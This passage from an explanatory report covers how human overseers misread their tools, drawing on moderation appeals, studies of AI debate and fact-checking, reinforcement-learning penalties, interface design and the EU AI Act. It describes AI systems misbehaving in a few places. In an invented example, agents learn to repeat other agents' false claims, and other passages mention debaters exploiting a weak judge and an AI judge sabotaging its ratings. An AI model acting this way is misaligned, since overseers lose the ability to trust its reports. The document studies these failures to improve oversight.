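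A more basic problem in the trial run was that some users did not know why they had been banned, so they could hardly spot that a moderator had misread something. A bug in a moderation tool left the reason out of the ban message in 4 of 88 cases. Of the 34 users who completed the form, 11 said they did not know why they had been banned. The researchers then let users who had received no reason bypass the form, and asked the others to copy out the reason they had been given.

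### What makes an appeal informative

A misreading comes to light only when someone compares the overseer's interpretation with the raw data. The user who was banned because of 12 reports would need a list showing that they came from two accounts, and the site could hide the names to protect the people who reported him. Dartmouth's committee gave students only selected lines from the log, and Australian Catholic University asked accused students for their search histories. In both cases the accused had to find the evidence, although the institution had better access to the tool.

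The data is of little use unless the reviewer understands the tool. Before deciding the appeal, she could write down what the counter measures and what else could have produced a 12. If she doesn't know, she needs to ask someone who does. She could ask the tool's makers, but they may be reluctant to admit its faults. The Post Office, for example, relied on a Fujitsu engineer as its expert. A reviewer should therefore ask for the maker's fault records as well as its assurances.

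Moderators then need to hear about reversals and the reasons for them. A moderator who imposed a ban learns very little from a notice that says only "Appeal granted". If the notice also explains that the counter includes repeat reports, she learns what she misunderstood, and the team has a reason to recheck every ban that relied on the counter. In the earlier example, only ten of the 500 sanctions based on the counter were reversed on appeal. If the reviewer had recorded the cause of even one of those reversals, the team could have searched for similar cases and found most of the other 490.

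### Checking sanctions that nobody appealed

Even a perfect appeals process would miss the 800 wrongly sanctioned users who never appealed. A site can look for such errors by choosing sanctions at random and reviewing them as thoroughly as if someone had appealed. If 10% of all sanctions are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 30 errors, and the site can estimate that its true error rate is between about 7% and 13%. If only 1% are wrong, the same sample will contain about three. The site could easily tell the two rates apart, even though the error rate estimated from appeals was 1% in both cases. Random checks matter even more when the sanction is a training penalty for an AI model, because no one is likely to appeal on the model's behalf.

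At half an hour per case, reviewing 300 sanctions takes 150 hours, compared with 5,000 for all 10,000. That is manageable for a company but a lot to ask of volunteers, who could instead check 50 for a rougher estimate. The site also must keep the raw data until the review, and reviewers may have to read private messages from people who never asked for a review. Like a dry run, a small sample can miss rare errors, so it makes sense to check a larger share of the most severe penalties.

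Random checks miss wrong sanctions when the reviewer misreads the tool in the same way as the original overseer. A site can guard against this by including a few cases whose facts it already knows, such as the ban of a harmless user whom two test accounts reported 12 times. If the reviewer upholds that ban, her other results are unreliable too.

Checking a criminal conviction properly takes far more than half an hour. For Horizon, it would have meant paying an independent expert to compare a sample of shortfalls with Fujitsu's fault records. Lord Beamish, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, told Parliament that the Post Office had instead spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position (Hansard).

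## Whether scalable oversight needs overseers who understand their tools

A site that rechecks 300 bans has an advantage over people who train AI systems, because a careful reviewer can usually find out what the user posted. In scalable oversight, the overseer may depend on a tool both for the facts and for help in weighing them. Nobody could expect her to understand everything about such a tool, and how much she needs to understand depends on the oversight method.

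### Three strengths of the assumption

The assumption that an overseer understands her tool can mean any of three things.

| What she knows | Exact statement | The moderator who sees "reported 12 times" |
|---|---|---|
| How the tool works | She can explain how it gets from the case to its output | She knows which database entries the counter adds up |
| What the output means | She can say which facts would make the output true, and which facts it leaves open | She knows that 12 reports arrived, perhaps from fewer than 12 people |
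| When to follow the tool | She acts on the output in the cases where doing so makes her verdict more likely to be right | She has noticed that counts under 20 often lead to wrong bans, so she checks those by hand |

Someone who knows how a tool works will usually know what its output means, but may still not know when to follow it. An engineer who trained a language model can understand it as well as anyone and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Conversely, a moderator who has learned to check low counts by hand can avoid most wrong bans while still mistakenly believing that the counter counts people.

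Misreading an output means not knowing what it means, which is different from over-reliance, a failure to know when to follow it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or an attitude. An experiment that counts how often people accept wrong advice therefore measures reliance, but it may reveal nothing about what they thought the advice meant.

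### What debate, critiques and fact-checking require

A judge in a debate needs to know that each debater defends an assigned side, so a confident argument is no sign of a correct answer. She must also be able to recognize a flaw when one debater points it out in the other's argument. She doesn't need to know how language models produce arguments.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested how easily style can sway such a judge in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever suspect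 that side accused. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. A participant could have understood what a debate was and still found the jargon convincing, so this result concerns reliance on debate rather than misunderstanding of it.

Debate can still help people who know nothing about how the debaters work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two claims about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, though more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and their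 accuracy did not improve.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that it can be enough for a system trained through debate to answer correctly most of the time, provided it is used where occasional errors can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

An AI-written critique points out supposed flaws in a piece of work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, but critics sometimes invented problems. The overseer therefore has to treat a critique as an allegation. If she treats it as a confirmed defect, she will penalize sound work whenever the critic invents a flaw. She doesn't need to know why critics invent flaws, as long as she can check the passage in question.

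What an overseer needs to know about an AI fact-checking tool depends on what the tool displays. If it shows only a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate", she mainly needs to know when to follow the verdict. If it adds "65% confidence", she also needs to know what the 65% refers to. If it shows quotations from websites, she has to judge whether they support the claim and remember that the tool chose them.

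### When a person improves on the tool

A simple formula shows when a person and a tool together do better than the tool alone:

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

Here *p* is how often the tool is right, *r* is how often the overseer ends up right when the tool is right, and *w* is how often she ends up wrong when the tool is wrong. If a tool is right 90% of the time and the overseer accepts 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its mistakes, the pair is right 87.5% of the time, which is worse than the tool alone. If she accepts only 30% of its mistakes, the pair is right 92.5% of the time.

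The overseer improves on the tool only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she spoils of its correct answers, or

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) > *p* × (1 − *r*).

In the example, she spoils 4.5 correct answers in every 100 cases. The tool makes ten mistakes in those cases, so she has to correct more than 45% of them to improve on the tool alone. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, an equally careful overseer would spoil about five correct answers and have only one mistake to correct. She would do better to follow the tool every time, unless she could learn to overrule it much more selectively.

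An overseer's understanding affects the formula's result only through *r* and *w*. An overseer who misreads a correct output may reject it, which lowers *r*, and one who thinks an output proves more than it does may accept more mistakes, which raises *w*. The formula also weights wrongful flags and missed faults equally, so it can't show how many of the errors would lead to wrong sanctions.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

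*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared several forms of AI help for people judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The AI tool searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Over 1,918 sentences, the tool alone was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the tool's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided people were more accurate.

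The researchers then formed ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the tool's output. The table gives the accuracy of three groups on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What participants saw | When the tool was right | When the tool was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
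| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure is an estimate from the other figures. The second row fits the formula, since 0.605 × 0.793 + 0.395 × 0.640 is about 0.733. Of the nine forms of help, only search results with quotations produced a statistically significant improvement. Adding the tool's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the tool was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

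A group that saw the tool argue for both verdicts, as in a short debate, scored 64.9%, which was not significantly different from having no help. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because that format had twice as much text as any other and nobody had trained the tool to argue both sides.

These results clearly show that participants relied too much on the tool, but they give only limited evidence of what participants understood about it. Participants saw an on-screen warning that the tool could mislead them, and those shown a confidence level could read an explanation of what it meant. People who saw both the verdict and the confidence level still followed wrong verdicts too often, even though the tool's confidence in all these sentences was low. Anyone who had read the explanation knew what the confidence level meant and followed the tool anyway. But participants had to open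 a menu to see the explanation, and the published results don't show how many understood it.

Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Even with the bonus, those who saw the tool's reasoning and verdict followed it too readily when it was wrong.

In the most accurate arrangement, the tool decided the cases where it was confident, and several people with search results and quotations voted on the rest. This raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% for the tool alone to 91.3%. However, some of these people had practiced in earlier rounds, and the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

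### Two studies of checking a mostly correct model

In Google DeepMind's main comparison, the people were better than the tool at the cases they judged. Scalable oversight is supposed to work when people are worse than the tool. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested that situation with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

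In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, and the model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants could question the model for as long as they liked, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy was 73% for those who read the arguments and 69% for those who didn't, compared with 75% for the model alone.

Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, so *w* was 62.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that *r* was about 82%. In every 100 questions, participants therefore corrected about nine of the model's mistakes and replaced about 13 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Some of the corrections were lucky, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced together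 the answer from what it told them.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Its 106 freelancers, who each earned at least $840, answered 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answers. They could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73%.

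After going online, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this was confirmation bias, because people expected the model to be right and grew more certain whenever they found support for any part of its answer. The quality of the help was also a problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful.

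Both studies are about reliance. Participants knew roughly how often the model was right, but that alone couldn't help them outperform it. Someone who knows only that each answer has a 75% chance of being correct should accept every answer. To do better, she needs information about which answers are wrong.

An overseer can sometimes rely on her own knowledge. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that experiment and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. That is a sensible way to use a tool, but it will help less as models come to know almost everything their overseers know.

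### A legal review tool that helped

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful combination. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued, made because the other side never responded. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes per case checking whether debt collectors have met the legal requirements. The researchers built a tool that indicates whether each requirement is met and links to the relevant lines in the case file.

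Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes for each of 12 real cases. They completed 204 case reviews with the tool and 204 without it. Reviews with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. On the average requirement, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the tool alone 93% and students with the tool 94%. The one-point difference between the last two is too small to show that students improved on the tool's own accuracy.

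Students using the tool sometimes accepted its wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of its mistakes, and its correct recommendations prevented more errors than its wrong ones caused.

The study counts wrongful flags separately. Some defects are minor enough for a debt collector to fix by amending the complaint. Unaided students wrongly found such a defect in 31% of the cases that had none, compared with 18% for students with the tool. Here the tool reduced the kind of error that can lead to a wrong sanction.

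The links may explain why the tool worked. A student who reads "the last payment was on December 4, 2022" can open the page and look for the date, which is much faster than searching some 55 pages for it. She needs to know what the law requires, which the training covered, but not how the tool found the line. This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether people understand what an output means. But no group received recommendations without links, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the links. Court staff who used the tool every day might also become less careful than students in a single session.

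### When the sanction is a training penalty

Misreading a recommendation about a training penalty can change how a model behaves in every later case, whereas misreading a legal recommendation affects one case. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common.

Random scoring mistakes do limited harm. Suppose good conduct should score +1 and bad conduct −1, but the overseer swaps the two scores in a random 5% of cases. Good conduct then scores 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9 on average, and bad conduct scores −0.9. The difference is slightly smaller, but training still favors good conduct. Misreading a tool is more dangerous because it can lead the overseer to give one kind of good conduct the wrong score nearly every time.

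In an invented example, AI agents take over unfinished programming work from other agents. In 300 of 10,000 handovers, the previous agent's notes falsely state that the code passed its tests. The new agent discovers this and either reports it or knowingly repeats the false claim. A monitoring tool flags text about deception, but the overseer believes a flag means the agent itself deceived someone. She scores every flagged handover −1 and every other one +1.

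| What the new agent does | Handovers | Flagged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the false claim | 200 | 190 | −0.9 |
| Knowingly repeats it | 100 | 30 | +0.4 |
| Finds nothing to report | 9,700 | 0 | +1.0 |

Of the 220 penalties, 190 are sanction errors. The overseer's scores are still right in 97.4% of all handovers, so a check of her overall accuracy would not cause alarm. But repeating a lie now scores better than exposing it, so training will push the agent to repeat lies.

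The results may then appear to confirm her belief. If the retrained agent reports only 20 of the next 300 false claims and repeats the other 280, the tool will flag 19 of the reports and 84 of the repetitions. Flags fall from 220 to 103, so the overseer may conclude that the penalties are working, even though deceptions have nearly tripled.

Reading even five of the original flagged transcripts would almost certainly have exposed the mistake. After training, the mistake would be harder to notice, since most flags would then be for real deception.

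None of the experiments above tested such a case. Other rewards for honesty might outweigh these penalties, and the habit of keeping quiet might not spread beyond handovers. However, there is some evidence that models learn to exploit a judge's errors. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

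### The comparison with thermometers

People use thermometers without knowing how they work, which is a good argument against requiring overseers to know how their tools work. But a parent who takes a child's temperature does know what a reading of 39°C means, and may know that a hot drink can distort it. Manufacturers can also test a thermometer against known temperatures, and nobody has trained it to give readings that people find convincing.

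*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out what a comparable check on an AI system would need. In one example, a language model states that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random, such as a speaker's available times, and checks them against fixed records. She doesn't have to know how the model made the schedule. If the schedule breaks 5% of a large number of requirements, each check has a 5% chance of finding a problem, whatever the model tells her. With 45 checks, she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

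The organizer can make mistakes too. Suppose she misreads the records in 1% of her checks and sees a conflict where there is none. If she runs 45 checks on each schedule and rejects it after one failed check, she will wrongly reject about 36% of perfect schedules, since 1 − 0.99<sup>45</sup> ≈ 0.36. With more checks, she would catch more bad schedules but also reject more good ones.

The comparison with thermometers holds only if an overseer has a check with a known chance of exposing a fault, a record that the AI can't influence, and an estimate of how often she gets the check wrong. The organizer has the first two, but someone who reads a description of a model's internal activity usually has none.

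### Learning from feedback

Overseers might learn when to follow a tool by seeing whether its verdicts turn out to be right. Feedback seemed to help in the coding experiment described earlier, where people fixed more of the hidden defects after seeing their first results.

Feedback works only if someone can determine the right answer and tell the overseer. Moderators seldom hear about their errors, and the right answer may be unknown when an AI system does work that people can't judge. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers from experts to become harder to collect as AI improves.

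An accurate tool also makes few mistakes for overseers to learn from. If it is right 95% of the time, 200 checked verdicts will include only about ten errors, which may be too few to show what kind of case it gets wrong. Trainers could speed up the learning by adding cases that the tool is known to misjudge, but they would have to say so, or people would think the tool was worse than it is. The lessons may also not carry over to other work, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at predicting a language model's performance in one domain from its performance in another.

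In a later round of the Google DeepMind experiments, the participants had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The tool's quotations no longer helped them, and seeing its full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. An overseer who had learned in the first round that the quotations were worth reading would have gained little from them in the later one.

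Correcting a misreading can take much less feedback if the overseer learns why she was wrong, as she would from an appeal. The overseer who penalized honest reports would learn what the flag meant from a single transcript with a note explaining that the agent was reporting someone else's deception.

### Replacing the human judge

If people misread their tools, developers could have another AI system judge instead. It could check the source of every quotation without getting tired, and modern models may already have more knowledge of the subject than the available people.

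Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debates as their human participants, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not significantly in statistical terms, and accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers had arranged for about half of the human participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and even after the debate people were right less often than GPT-5.2 had been before it. The results show that an AI judge can't be assumed to benefit from a method just because people do, but they don't show that people are better judges.

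Adding more copies of the same judge didn't help either. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 judges true or false beliefs about each topic and had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave way to the majority more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). Panels of seven were no more accurate. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, which suggests that AI judges are more useful together when they make different mistakes.

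Jain and colleagues give two reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become more accurate. People's values change, so someone has to ask them what they want in new situations. A capable AI judge might also sabotage its ratings, and people need a way to detect this.

An AI judge can also repeat a misreading by the person who writes its instructions. If she tells it to penalize every agent flagged for deception, it may punish honest reports as she did, but faster. A better judge might notice the problem by reading the transcripts, but its developers would need correctly labeled transcripts to test whether it does. Whoever labeled them would have to know that an agent can be flagged for talking about deception without having deceived anyone.

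## Interface designs that help overseers read their tools correctly

The overseer who penalized honest agents thought a flag meant that the agent had lied. A line under each flag, such as "This transcript mentions deception, perhaps by someone else," could have corrected her. That line wouldn't help a teacher who confuses two percentages or a principal who doesn't know that an alert is over. Different misreadings need different designs, and researchers have tested some of these designs far more thoroughly than others.

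| What the overseer gets wrong | Design that addresses it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| What a percentage means | Counts from a single group of cases | Strong for solving written problems, none on sanctions |
| How much a weak score is worth | Hiding the score | A reason from the manufacturer, but no published results |
| When to follow the tool | Asking for her own judgment first | Mixed results from experiments |
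| Whether an alert is still live | Showing its status beside the evidence | Documented failures without it, but no experiment |
| What a command does | A preview before it and a confirmation after it | Small studies of what users want and can learn to use |

### Counts instead of percentages

Natural frequencies are counts made by dividing one group of cases into subgroups. In the earlier class, AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays. The detector flags 95 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. A teacher who knows only the percentages (1%, 95% and 5%) needs Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that AI wrote a flagged essay. With the counts, she can add 95 and 495 and see that AI wrote 95 of the 590 flagged essays.

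The counts must all come from the same group. "The detector flags 95 of 100 AI essays and 5 of 100 human essays" also uses whole numbers, but it leaves out how rare AI essays are, so a teacher could easily conclude that 95 of every 100 flags are right.

Natural frequencies help a lot with Bayesian reasoning problems, but most people still get them wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people found the right answer with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Some groups do better. Medical students' success rate rose from 7% to 45% in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and managers' rose from 19.7% to 38.8% in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. Weber and colleagues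 found that many of those who failed had converted the counts back into probabilities and then struggled with the calculation.

These experiments gave people the figures and asked them to work out the answer. A detector could display the answer itself: "AI wrote 95 of the last 590 essays flagged in classes like yours." More than 24% of teachers would probably understand that, but the experiments didn't test such a display or measure how many accusations people made.

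Finding the right counts is harder, because someone has to establish who wrote those 590 essays. If the university can only guess that AI wrote between 1% and 30% of all essays, anywhere from 16 to 89 of every 100 flags from the same detector could be right. Displaying that range would at least warn the teacher that a flag doesn't prove that AI wrote the essay.

Sometimes an institution knows how often its tool's predictions are right but doesn't show overseers the figure. Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict which inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi rates as high-risk reoffend. The officials who use the system don't see this number on the screen, though it would fit on one line as "18 of every 100 inmates with this rating reoffended." They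 disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, but that rate covers all its ratings, so it doesn't measure how often they wrongly accept a high-risk one.

### Turnitin's asterisk

Turnitin hides its least reliable AI-detection scores. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide, essays that score from 1% to 19% have shown an asterisk instead of a number since July 8, 2024. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* explains that false positives are more common in this range and that the asterisk is meant to reduce misinterpretation. Turnitin also doesn't highlight any sentences in these essays.

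The asterisk removes a number that teachers might misread, but it still shows that the detector found something, because an essay in which it found nothing gets 0%. The teacher can't see whether the score was 2% or 19%, or which sentences produced it. In a 5,000-word essay, 19% could be 950 words. If the student pasted them from a chatbot, the asterisk hides real evidence. If she wrote them herself and the asterisk makes her teacher suspicious, the two of them can't look at the passages and discuss them. Teachers would be less likely to read the words "no reliable result" as a hint that the student cheated.

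A cutoff also exaggerates the difference between scores on either side of it. An essay at 20% gets a number and colored highlighting, although its score is probably little more reliable than a score of 19%. And the asterisk doesn't help a teacher who thinks a score of 84% means an 84% chance that the student is guilty.

Turnitin's guide gives no figures on whether accusations fell after the change. A university could check its own records to see whether teachers reported students with scores of 1% to 19% before July 2024 more often than they reported students with an asterisk afterwards. Essays that scored 20% or more would serve as a comparison group, in case teachers became more or less suspicious in general.

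Hiding weak results could also make people more willing to believe the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser twice displayed "No advice available", and the instructions explained that it gave advice only when its input was judged useful. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those with the selective adviser accepted this advice, compared with 38% of those whose adviser had always given advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly but not significantly lower with the selective adviser.

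The advice in this experiment was always sound, and the researchers withheld it at random. The advice was no better when the adviser seemed selective, so the self-rated experts were responding to the apparent selectiveness itself. Choosing investments is very different from judging students, but a confident teacher might react to the asterisk in the same way and give a 25% score more weight than before. This would be an improvement only if such scores should carry more weight.

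### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to stop and think before they accept its answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" prompts a doctor to question a first impression. In software, this usually means asking for the user's own judgment before showing the tool's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test with AI advice. In it, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

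| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with forcing must also have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. Their accuracy when the AI was right works out to about 67%, compared with 72% for those who saw the explanation immediately.

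Only one of the three designs made people answer first, and the three did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is what helped. Agudo and colleagues tested this directly with mock criminal cases, in which participants read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was guilty, either before or after seeing an AI system's estimate. When the estimate contradicted the testimony, participants who saw the estimate before judging were less accurate.

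In a less encouraging study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who made their own estimates before seeing the AI's still settled, on average, about halfway between the two. They gave the AI more weight under time pressure.

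In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on a newer kind of output, the plan an AI system proposes before it writes a document. The 214 participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both, or neither. The paper's summary recommends the assumption questions. People who answered them accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than people who answered none. One analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions.

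Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait before each of 200 alerts would take 100 minutes of a moderator's day. Users may also resent it. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its AI was wrong. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although those who answered them accepted the largest number of faulty drafts. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

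Having overseers answer before they see the tool's output mainly protects against over-reliance, and only if they have other evidence to judge. A moderator can read a post before she sees "reported 12 times", but Dartmouth's committee had little to consider besides the log. Catching a misreading would require a question about the tool, such as "Could fewer than 12 people have sent these reports?" None of these experiments tested such a question on people who impose sanctions.

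The first question should also allow the answer "I can't tell". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), just having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered. An overseer who is offered "I can't tell" only after seeing the tool's verdict may never choose it.

### Showing an alert's status and a command's effect

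The failures at Kenwood High School and Discord suggest some rules for displays that show the state of a case and let an overseer act on it.

The display should show the current status beside the evidence, not in a separate message like the one Kenwood's principal overlooked. It should also show when the status was last updated, because a status can go out of date. If the connection fails, "Status unknown since 7:05 p.m." is safer than a screen that still reads "Live". Even a forcing design should never withhold the status, because a principal who had to judge the picture first might call the police before learning that the alert was over.

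Overseers should be able to see what a command will do before they give it. A button marked "Remove" might hide a post or delete it, and might also add a strike to the author's record. If the button is marked "Remove post and add a third strike (bans the user for 30 days)", the moderator knows what she is about to do. An "Are you sure?" prompt doesn't help if she is sure but wrong about what the button does. For a rule that will act on thousands of posts, a dry run can show its effects before it is applied.

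After an overseer acts, the display should report the actual state of the account or post, which is what Discord's reviewers needed. If a ban starts at midnight, the overseer needs one message saying it is scheduled and another when it begins.

Research on what overseers want supports parts of this advice. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people who had graded work in psychology or computer science spent 20 minutes checking an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. They then designed, on paper, the interface they would have liked.

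Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, an approach they later called inefficient. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because of how the answers were laid out. Two groups therefore left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark. Participants also wanted to see how confident the AI was, which parts of an answer had determined the mark, and which students were close to failing.

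Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into 12 points for designers to consider. The one closest to the rules above is feedback on what an intervention changes. If an overseer adjusts the grading scheme, for example, she should immediately see how the distribution of marks shifts. Two groups wanted the AI to have a human-like or animal character, but the researchers warn that this may increase bias. Nobody tested whether any of the paper designs would help people catch more errors or make fewer wrong corrections.

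### One alert screen, element by element

Gaube and colleagues separate three conditions for monitoring: availability, noticing and interpretation. The distinction is useful to a designer because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Kenwood's principal had been sent the cancellation, so sending it again in the same form might not have helped. Intervention has two further conditions: the overseer must have the authority and skill to act, and a suitable action must be available in time.

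In this invented example, the framework guides the redesign of a screen for the overseer who penalized agents for reporting other agents' false claims. Her old screen showed only "DECEPTION 0.91" in red, a link to the transcript, and buttons marked "Penalize" and "Dismiss". The new screen contains these elements, from top to bottom.

| Element | What the screen shows | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
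| Status | "Open. No one has reviewed this alert. Updated 2:32 p.m." | Noticing |
| Meaning of the flag | "This transcript contains text about deception. The agent may be describing what someone else did." | Interpretation |
| Evidence | The flagged sentence in context, beside the earlier agent's notes and the real test results | Availability |
| Question | "Who first made the false claim, and did this agent report it or repeat it?", with "I can't tell" as an option | Interpretation |
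| Track record, after she answers | "In 30 of the last 220 flagged handovers, the agent had repeated a false claim." | Interpretation |
| Commands | "Score −1: training will make this behavior rarer", "Score +1: training will make it more common" and "Ask a second reviewer" | Intervention |
| Confirmation | "Recorded: −1. You can change this until training starts at 6 p.m." | Intervention |

The interface omits the 0.91 score because the overseer doesn't need it once she has the transcript, and she might mistake it for the probability that the agent lied. It shows the tool's track record only after she answers, since a reviewer who knows that most flags are harmless might stop reading the transcripts.

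In the original example, the overseer penalized all 190 flagged agents that had honestly reported a false claim, along with 30 that had repeated one. Suppose that with the new screen she judges 90% of each group correctly. She then wrongly penalizes 19 honest agents and rightly penalizes 27 dishonest ones. Counting the handovers that were never flagged, reporting a false claim now scores +0.81 on average and repeating one scores +0.46. Training would now favor honesty, whereas the old scores of −0.9 and +0.4 favored repeating the claim. Repeating it still scores well because the tool misses 70 of the 100 cases, and changing how its flags are displayed can't fix that.

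The 90% is an assumption, and seven elements may be too many for someone who reviews hundreds of alerts a day. A developer could test the screen by giving each version to a different group of overseers, with transcripts whose facts the developer already knows, and counting wrong penalties and missed lies separately.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require some of this. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires suppliers to design systems classified as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The article lists over-reliance separately from misreading, and requires that overseers also be able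 to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much.

The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. A second check would catch some careless comparisons, but a lookalike can mislead both checkers.

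These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in education and law enforcement. For AI built into a product or serving as a safety component of one, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

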